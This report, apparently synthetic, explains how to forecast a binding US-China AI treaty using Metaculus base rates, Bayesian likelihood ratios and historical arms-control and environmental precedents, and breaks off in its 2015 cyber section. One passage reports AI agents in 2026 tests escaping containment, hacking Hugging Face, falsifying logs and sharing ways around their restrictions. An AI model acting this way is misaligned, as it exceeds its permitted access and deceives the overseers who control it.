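# Signposts for Updating Forecasts of an International AI Agreement

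## The agreement being forecast and where talks stand

An international agreement on advanced AI would bind the states that join it to rules on how companies and governments build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No such agreement binds the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based. Governments have discussed AI risks at the United Nations since 2013, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said on the podcast *Global Dispatches*, and in 2026 the two countries agreed to hold their own talks. A forecast of whether those talks will produce binding rules needs to define exactly what counts as an agreement, because much of what newspapers call an agreement on AI imposes no obligations.

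### The target

The agreement being forecast would create obligations under international law for both the US and China, and would control or monitor AI development. Most of that wording comes from *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores people's probabilities.

A state can sign a treaty without becoming party to it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party is a state that has accepted a treaty's obligations and for which the treaty is in force. The US and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about a treaty "signed by" the two countries. Its probability for 2030 was about twice as high as the probability that they would be party to one,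 though only 19 people had answered and the two probabilities were recorded months apart.

A limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model would control development, and a duty to report large training runs to an inspectorate would monitor it. A promise about what armies may do with finished models does neither, even if it is in a treaty. The agreement can be anything from a two-country pact to a UN convention with 150 members, as long as both powers are members.

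The most likely borderline case may be a legal duty for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents. If the duty covered only attacks by systems already in use, it would not apply to development and so would not meet the working definition. It would meet the definition if it also covered failures in laboratory tests, because that would be a limited form of monitoring. Other wordings would exclude it. For example, a later Metaculus question is about whether the two countries will reach an agreement to "limit" frontier AI development before 2029, which leaves out pure monitoring, so a probability for one question can't simply be used for the other.

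### From a remark to a treaty

Several easier steps fall short of the agreement being forecast, and the lowest of these is a leader's remark. On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

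In a joint statement, both governments endorse the same text. The best-known example on AI dates from November 2024, when Xi and then-President Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called it a first for the two nuclear powers. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was not a formal agreement.

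A communication channel sets up procedures and gives each side someone who can send a warning and someone who must answer one. It lets the sides share information but doesn't restrict what either can do.

The next step is a political commitment, a promise about conduct that carries no legal obligation. Governments often make such promises in joint statements, so the two steps overlap, but a joint statement may only record a shared opinion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something close to a commitment after the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. He said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this understanding in the written statements from the talks ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither side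 has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The highest level of agreement is a treaty or executive agreement. Under US law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, while the president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote, on his own authority or under an act of Congress. Both bind the country under international law, so a hostile Senate makes a binding agreement harder to reach but not impossible.

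Governments can take one of the lower steps and go no further, because each is useful on its own. Two rivals that want no limits on their AI programmes may still want a telephone line so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. Brookings recommends a dialogue in which each side shares how it assesses and reduces particular risks. It says this would not be a negotiation, but could lead to understandings short of formal commitments.

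Each higher step also adds a requirement. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. For a treaty, they would also need a way to check compliance. In the two years since the Lima statement, it has led to no binding text on AI.

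The specialists VOA cites disagree about how far the present steps can lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Melanie Sisson of Brookings also expects no breakthrough soon, but sees even a modest agreement as a foundation for later ones. For a modest agreement to lead to an ambitious one, something would have to change in between, and most of the signposts are candidates for that change.

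### Why these two countries decide the matter

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI models. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia. It calls for mandatory testing before release and for governments to explore an international institution with verification powers. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the US and China did not sign. The 22 signatories could regulate how people use AI on their own territory, but they could not send inspectors into most of the laboratories that develop frontier models.

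Some legislators object to leaving the matter to the countries that build the models. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network that supports a UN convention, argues that countries without large laboratories are using AI in public services and infrastructure with no say over how companies build or release it. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't change who can enforce limits on the laboratories.

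*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a forum post, makes the usual argument that the United States and China may each refuse to regulate AI alone for fear of giving the other an advantage, and that a treaty would remove this fear by binding both at once. Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, draws a different conclusion from the rivalry. He argues that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China allows, and so should make that lead as large as possible.

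Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that a growing American lead will make Washington much more willing to accept limits, which is what should happen if Amodei is right. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is more anxiety than capability, and that no measured lead will settle it. A forecaster has to take some position on this disagreement before interpreting news about the size of the lead.

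In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a treaty advocate argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that believed this would have a reason, absent from most arms races, to hold back regardless of what its rival did. It would also have a strong reason to find out what the rival was doing.

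### AI agents outside their test environments

A real example of that kind of danger occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents. These are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

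VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the intrusion and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The UN's scientific panel on AI called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control.

*U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes an earlier case, from the spring, in which OpenAI agents turned an abandoned German software wiki into a message board. They posted roughly 18,000 times and shared techniques for getting around their restrictions. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Anthropic also reported that a configuration error had given its AI systems internet access during evaluations, and that they had then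 reached third parties' systems.

Biometric Update notes that the Hugging Face, Australian and Anthropic incidents all happened in testing, before the systems reached any customer. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered them. This strengthens the case for an agreement that covers development, but that is also the most intrusive kind and the hardest for either power to accept.

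Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) dates from 19 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted the decision to talk. It plausibly gave the two governments another subject to discuss. Triolo names an agent's unauthorised entry into websites or other internet resources in either country as a likely trigger for a warning between the governments. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way. Khalid adds that neither the wiki episode nor the Hugging Face attack involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer, which makes it awkward for Washington to present the danger as foreign.

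Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The incidents of 2026 were mild by that standard. They alarmed governments but did them little harm, and the two powers have so far promised only better communication.

### The position in December 2026

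In late September the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an incident channel for warning each other directly of serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side, and they match closely except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue), while Beijing's English text uses "AI Dialogue".

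*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent had proposed an alert system only days earlier, and that chip export controls were kept out of the discussion. The September texts do not define "incident". Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November, but it remains unclear whether they held a separate round or whether the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen took its place.

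Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump declared in November that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The remark about joint guardrails came a day after that report. The two positions may be compatible if Trump objects to UN rules but not to a deal with Xi, though he has not said so.

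In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

At home, the administration relies on voluntary commitments from companies. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia would hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The accord creates no obligation between states, though an international agreement could later build on the auditors and internal controls.

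### Signposts and how they bear on an agreement

A signpost is an observable event or trend, named in advance, whose occurrence or absence should change a forecast. Suppose a couple want to know whether the restaurant being built on their corner will open by summer. They learn little from a banner that reads "opening soon", since the owner would hang it even if the money were running out. They learn more if workers carry in an oven, and more again if the owner still has no licence in May. They should choose these two signposts in March, before seeing what happens, because afterwards they could interpret almost anything as a good sign.

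A binding AI agreement probably needs a good deal of four things: willingness from the two governments, the ability to check each other's compliance, support at home, and a shared understanding of the risk. A signpost may be evidence about any of these, but a strong sign of one counts for less while another is missing.

Leaders' statements are the most direct evidence of willingness to reach an agreement and the easiest to produce. Chip export controls show how far Washington treats China as an adversary to hold back, and Washington could offer to relax them in negotiations. Summit agendas show whether governments are committing officials' time to the subject and setting a deadline.

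Verification is how one party establishes that another is keeping an agreement. Better verification technology could make possible a treaty that both sides would otherwise refuse as unenforceable. Chinese participation in joint AI testing would help more modestly, by giving the two countries common methods of measurement. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release.

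A US law on frontier AI would provide domestic legal support for an agreement by giving the government the means to keep an international commitment, starting with the incident reports that Triolo says an effective channel requires. Companies can strengthen or weaken political support by lobbying for or against international rules, and they hold much of the technical knowledge that negotiators would need.

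Scientific assessments can improve governments' understanding of risk by giving them findings that neither side can dismiss as the other's propaganda. Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalls that developing countries suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. She now sees more agreement that safety needs to be discussed.

Agreements that other countries make without the US or China are the hardest to interpret. They could provide a ready-made text and some pressure to join, or they could absorb other countries' effort because the US and China will not act.

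## Setting a starting probability and sizing an update

A forecaster needs a starting probability before a signpost can raise or lower it. The obvious public source is the Metaculus question on whether the US and China will be party to an AI treaty, which is also the basis for this report's working definition.

### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus opened the question on 12 March 2024 and will close it on 1 January 2040. The forecasters' combined probabilities have drifted down a little.

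| Date of forecast | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% |
| November 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% |

The November values are the newest archived ones, so they predate everything that happened in 2026.

The phrase "in the following years" in the title leaves open whether "2030" means the start or the end of that year. Metaculus resolved the row for 2025 as "no" on 1 January 2025, which only makes sense if the deadline was the start of the year. The 2030 row is therefore almost certainly about a treaty that binds both countries before 1 January 2030.

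These percentages come from very few people. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects related questions, listed 22 forecasters in autumn 2025 and a probability of 16% for 2030. On the same page, 26 forecasters put the chance that both countries would sign such a treaty before 2030 at 26%. Together, these figures imply a roughly 60% chance that, if both countries sign in time, the treaty also binds them by the deadline.

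### From a deadline to a yearly rate

Probabilities with different deadlines are hard to compare until the forecaster converts them into a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate h stays constant, the probability p that the event happens within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Rearranged, this gives:

h = −ln(1 − p) / t

There are 4.36 years between late August 2025 and 1 January 2030. If p is 17%, the rate is −ln(0.83)/4.36 = 0.186/4.36, or about 4.3% a year.

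By early December 2026, 3.07 years remain. At the same rate, the chance of a treaty in that time is 1 − e^(−0.043 × 3.07), or about 12%. The forecast is five percentage points lower only because less time is left. The calculations below start from this 12%.

The passage of time also explains the drift in the table. The October 2024 forecast of 20% implies the same 4.3% chance a year, and ten months without a treaty at that rate would lower it to 17%. Apart from the lack of a treaty, forecasters apparently learned nothing in those months that changed their forecast for 2030.

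The 12% figure can be checked against a Metaculus question with more forecasters. In June 2026, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the US and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That is about 3.7% a year, and at that rate the chance from December 2026 to the start of 2030 would be 11%. The match with 12% is reassuring but partly luck, because the Metaculus question leaves out agreements that only monitor development and its title doesn't require a treaty.

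Another comparison suggests a lower probability. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on a 2021 Metaculus question gave a 5% chance that the US would sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031, or about 1% a year. That outcome requires only a signature from one of the two powers, though banning a class of weapons is a more drastic step than requiring reports of training runs. A forecaster who finds the comparison persuasive should start well below 12%.

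The constant rate is a simplification. The November 2025 values imply about 4.5% a year until 2030, 2.3% a year from 2030 to 2035 and 2.9% a year after that. The rate may be highest before 2030 because forecasters think the next few years are the best opportunity for a treaty, but 22 people answering each row without checking it against the others could easily produce the same pattern.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

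Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 12% is odds of 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136, which is about 1 to 7. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable an event is if an agreement is coming, divided by how probable it is if none is coming. If an event has a ratio of 1.5, multiplying the starting odds of 0.136 by 1.5 gives new odds of 0.205, and dividing 0.205 by 1.205 gives a probability of 17%. With a ratio of 3, the new odds are 0.409 and the probability is 29%. An event that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however much coverage it gets.

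The fall from 17% to 12% follows the same rule. Assuming a constant rate, about 5 of the original 17 percentage points covered the 15 months that have passed. The chance of still having no treaty in December 2026 was therefore 69% if one was coming before 2030, and 100% if not. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of these chances, 0.69, gives new odds equivalent to 12%.

Nobody can measure these ratios for AI, because the US and China have never concluded a treaty on it. There is no record of how often a summit or a new law came before one, and older treaties on other subjects are an imperfect substitute. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the event would be if a treaty followed and how likely it would be if none did. It helps to estimate the two probabilities separately, because people who go straight to the ratio tend to think only about the case where a treaty follows.

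Metaculus has asked about such effects directly. Eleven forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did not. On those figures, a ban or forced sale would make the odds about five times lower. However, the US did act against TikTok, and the 1% forecast may have kept falling as its deadline approached, so some of the gap may be unrelated to TikTok.

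More often, forecasters note only a direction. Metaculus has a question on whether a new international organization focused on AI safety will be established with at least three G7 members before 2029, which stood at 35% in July 2026. Users list "key factors" that increase or decrease the likelihood. They marked possible US opposition to AI safety agreements as a decrease and US opposition to international AI oversight as an increase. One of those labels is probably a mistake, and someone who had to write down two probabilities would be more likely to catch it.

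### When an expected event does not happen

Suppose a forecaster is watching for a joint US-China statement on AI safety during 2027. The probability of such a statement might be 0.9 if a treaty is coming before 2030. It might still be 0.6 if no treaty is coming, because leaders like to have something to announce, and the Lima statement of 2024 led to no treaty. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 if the statement is issued and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 if it isn't.

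A year without a statement should therefore move the forecast further than a statement would. From a starting probability of 12%, a statement raises the forecast to 17%, while a year without one lowers it to about 3%. The same is true of any step that governments would almost certainly take on the way to a treaty but often take even when no treaty follows.

Rare steps work the other way round. For example, the chance that the two governments open formal treaty negotiations in 2027 might be 0.5 if a treaty is coming and 0.05 if not.

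| Event in 2027 | Ratio if it occurs | Ratio if it doesn't | Forecast if it occurs | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | 1.5 | 0.25 | 17% | 3% |
| Formal negotiations open | 10 | 0.53 | 58% | 7% |

A forecaster can check these estimates before the event, because the average of the two possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting forecast. The overall chance of a joint statement is 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.6, or 63.6%. The weighted average is therefore 0.636 × 17.0% + 0.364 × 3.3%, or about 12%, which matches the starting forecast. A forecaster who would raise the forecast by five points after a statement, but wouldn't lower it without one, is either starting too low or overrating the statement.

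The forecast should also fall gradually as time passes without the statement. If the statement is equally likely to come at any time in 2027, then by the end of June the ratio for not having seen one is 0.55 / 0.70, or 0.79, and the forecast should be just under 10%. Most of the fall comes in the second half of the year, as less time remains for the statement to come.

Setting a starting probability and updating it both require a deadline and a strict test of what counts as an agreement. In June 2026 the US and Iran both announced an agreement to end hostilities. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket had bet more than $345 million on it. Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, while the arrangement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days and nobody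 had signed a formal document.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that its median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models, but a forecaster who had only "government restricts AI model" in mind would have counted it.

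*US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026), a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, uses a tighter definition. It counts near-identical texts that the two governments publish within 24 hours of each other as a joint statement, but it excludes mutual recognition of separate national standards and vague promises to work toward safety.

### Lead time and old news

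Lead time is the interval between a signpost and the agreement it points to. If drafting and approving a treaty takes at least 18 months, negotiations must open by mid-2028 for a treaty to bind both countries before January 2030. The absence of negotiations in December 2026 is then weak evidence against such a treaty, but in July 2028 it would be nearly conclusive.

This is also the best argument against lowering the estimate from 17% to 12%. Using a constant rate assumes that a treaty could have arrived in any month since August 2025. If the 2025 forecasters thought a treaty was impossible before 2028, its absence in 2026 was no evidence either way, and the estimate should still be 17%, apart from any adjustment for the preparatory steps. The right starting value is probably between 12% and 17%, and 12% is the cautious choice.

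The strongest signs of an agreement usually have the shortest lead times. A signed text is excellent evidence, but it comes too late for anyone who wanted to prepare for the negotiations. A harder problem is that alarm about AI could also come late, making an agreement more probable but much less useful. Bristol AI Safety Centre's *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* defines a risk awareness moment as the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme measures possible. The report investigates whether that moment can come in both the US and China while an agreement could still meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction.

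A forecaster also has to avoid updating twice on the same news. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (TIME, 22 September 2026), Charlie Campbell wrote that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. The two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks. Anyone who had followed these developments had little reason to change their forecast much when the governments announced the SI Dialogue days after the article appeared.

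In the joint-statement example, suppose officials brief reporters in advance, and the chance of a statement rises from 64% to 95%. If the briefing reveals nothing else, the forecast should rise at once to 0.95 × 17.0% + 0.05 × 3.3%, or 16.3%. The statement itself then raises the forecast by less than one percentage point, to 17.0%.

The date of the starting probability determines which events a forecaster can still count as evidence. The 9% from June 2026 already reflects the May agreement to talk, so a forecaster who starts there can't count that agreement again. The 12% comes from a 2025 forecast, so anyone starting from it still has to update on all the events of 2026. If some of those events share a cause, treating them as independent would count part of the same evidence twice.

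### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Multiplying one guess by another produces a figure, such as 17%, that can look more precise than it is, especially since the available forecasts come from few people. Between January and autumn 2025, the probability on Metaculus that the two powers would sign a treaty before 2035 fell from 59% to 40%, while the number of forecasters rose only from 19 to 26. In May 2026 the Manifold question showed a 25% chance although nobody had traded on it, and its author's automated forecast was 7%. When Metaculus held a workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers rated the results as having "low to moderate resilience".

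Agreement between forecasters doesn't show that a starting probability is accurate either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares three answers to a question about 2040. Two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording. All three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check until 2040.

Giving ranges is a better way to handle the guesswork than leaving out the numbers. A commentator who calls a summit "a significant step" has also made an estimate, but readers can't tell whether it means two points or twenty. With a starting probability between 5% (as for the weapons treaty) and 17%, and a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 2, the updated probability is between 6% and 29%. That range is wide, but it still rules out both the view that a treaty is practically impossible and the view that it is more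 likely than not.

Most people's ranges are probably too narrow. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, the full spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's range.

The other answer is to score forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 12% scores 0.014 if no treaty comes and 0.774 if one does. But the treaty question will resolve only once, in 2030, and it would take around 200 resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster's 12% is right or should have been 17%.

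Signposts resolve much sooner. A forecaster can write down today the chance that the SI Dialogue meets by June or that Congress passes a reporting law in 2027, and have a few dozen results before the decade ends. Those results will expose errors larger than the gap between 12% and 17%, though they won't settle which of those two estimates was better. If someone gives 20 events an 80% chance each and only 10 happen, the likelihood ratios behind those forecasts deserve little trust as well.

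## What came before earlier arms control and environmental treaties

Earlier negotiations on other subjects offer some evidence about which signposts matter. Nine cases since 1946 show roughly what a well-informed observer could have seen before signature, and how far ahead. Five ended in a treaty that the main powers joined. Of the other four, two collapsed during negotiations, one produced a treaty that the US signed but never ratified, and one produced a promise that China seems to have kept for only a few years.

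### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a UN commission that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic activity and send inspectors to any country. The plan never took effect, despite good signs. The leaders of the US, Britain and Canada had called for international control in November 1945, and in September 1946 a committee of scientists that included Soviet members found no technical reason why control could not work. But the US would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. During the talks Congress also passed a law that barred officials from sharing atomic secrets even with allies. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the commission voted on the plan in December.

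A dispute over inspection also held up a ban on nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a country could test in secret. According to declassified documents collected in National Security Archive (2003), they reported that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three stopped for almost three years.

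In late 1958, the Limited Test Ban Treaty was still five years away, though a forecaster then would probably have expected a treaty soon. The US kept pressing for inspectors on Soviet soil, while Moscow regarded them as spies (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The two sides came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960, until Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

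On 10 June 1963, eight weeks before the test ban treaty was signed, President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the US would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as no other country did. On 2 July the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, an idea he had rejected for years. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text in ten days. The US, the Soviet Union and the UK signed the treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after Kennedy promised the military an aggressive programme of underground tests.

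Kennedy's pause in testing is famous, but it was weaker than Eisenhower's, which covered every kind of test. A forecaster therefore could not have used a pause to tell which talks would succeed. Khrushchev's reply was much better evidence because it removed the issue that had been blocking agreement.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of ground-launched missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. President Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles six years earlier, but his proposal made no progress for most of that time. The informative signs were later changes in the Soviet position. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises on its territory. In February 1987, nine months before the treaty's signing, Mikhail Gorbachev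 stopped making a missile deal conditional on limits to US missile defence.

### Biological and chemical weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, just over 28 months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates the memorandum that began his policy review to 28 May 1969. The review concluded that the weapons gave the US no compelling military advantage. In March 1971, about a year before signature, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that one treaty cover both biological and chemical weapons.

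The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2012) says the Biological Weapons Convention has lacked robust verification from the beginning. Governments could accept that because the United States had already decided it did not want the weapons, and so had little to lose if others cheated. The Soviet Union did cheat, running a large secret programme that outlasted the Cold War. Even though the United States had renounced the weapons, the Senate had still not ratified the convention by the end of Nixon's first term, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

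Member states tried to add the missing checks later. In September 1994 they agreed on a mandate to negotiate measures to strengthen the convention, a process that Dando and Whitby (2025) recall from their involvement as members of civil society. President Clinton called for an international inspection system in his State of the Union address of January 1998, but the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. The Bangor Daily News' *Biological weapons protocol talks unresolved* reports that the chief US negotiator said inspections could expose US companies' trade secrets and compromise national security. The objection about trade secrets was predictable, since American drug companies had opposed routine inspections throughout the talks.

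Chemical companies had reacted differently to a similar demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 13 January 1993, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. Industry representatives from many countries had endorsed a ban on chemical weapons 40 months earlier, at a conference in Canberra in September 1989, and the main US trade association helped work out inspection rules its members could accept. The convention also restricts chemical trade with countries that have not joined, so American firms had a reason to want the US to join. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy all US chemical weapons once the treaty was in force.

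The US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private companies came last. Congress passed it in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty and nearly six years after it was signed. A 1985 act had already ordered the army to destroy old chemical weapons, partly to make way for newer ones.

### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It is the one success in which domestic regulation came well before the treaty. Two chemists proposed in 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, and the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In March 1978, nine and a half years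 before the treaty, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other US agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosols. The ban cut US CFC consumption by nearly half, according to EPA (1993).

The ban changed what American producers wanted from a treaty. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that they lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the ban, while European governments let their own producers keep selling. DuPont, the world's largest producer, later said it would support international limits only with assurances that the treaty would give European companies no advantage.

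For several years, though, an agreement looked less likely. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy cut its estimate of future ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes. A forecaster who treated the 1978 ban as the start of steady progress would have been wrong for seven years. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

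DuPont changed its position in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began and a year before the treaty was signed. In its position statement, DuPont still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but it called for a protocol to limit emissions worldwide. It said companies could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if they had the right incentives.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit was a large part of DuPont's motive. CFCs earned little by then, the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and customers would not pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict domestic rules if it did nothing. Falkner (2005) argues more broadly that companies help to shape treaties through the technology they choose to develop. DuPont's support was still limited in early 1988, after the signing, when its chairman saw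 no need for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

The US government made its decision almost entirely out of public view. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) shows that the Cabinet was split until June 1987. The State Department warned that without a treaty the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict American companies alone. In May, Reagan's economic advisers calculated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut would be about 100 times the costs. Reagan sided with the State Department in late June, less than three months before signature, and the White House chose not to publicise his decision.

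Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came shortly afterwards, and an international panel confirmed the link in March 1988. The US issued its rule implementing the treaty in August 1988, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

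The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which governments adopted on 11 December 1997, had firmer science behind it. In 1995 the UN's climate panel had concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. President Clinton set out a US emissions target seven weeks before the final text. But on 25 July 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy. Kyoto set no limits for China or other developing countries. The US signed in 1998, but Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

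The resolution was public 20 weeks before the treaty text and was the clearest warning in any of the nine cases. But it was a warning about ratification, so someone forecasting only signature would have been right to discount it. Most large American energy companies also opposed Kyoto. Maxwell and Briscoe, writing in the same year, expected climate policy to be harder than ozone policy because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries while its benefits would be widely spread.

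### The 2015 cyber commitment

The only US–China case, a political commitment rather than a treaty, is also the closest to the talks now under way. On 25 September 2015 Obama announced, with Xi beside him, that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain.

In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai describe how pressure on Beijing built for more than a year. US prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 news reports suggested that sanctions on Chinese companies were imminent. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit to Washington, so Beijing sent a senior party official to negotiate.

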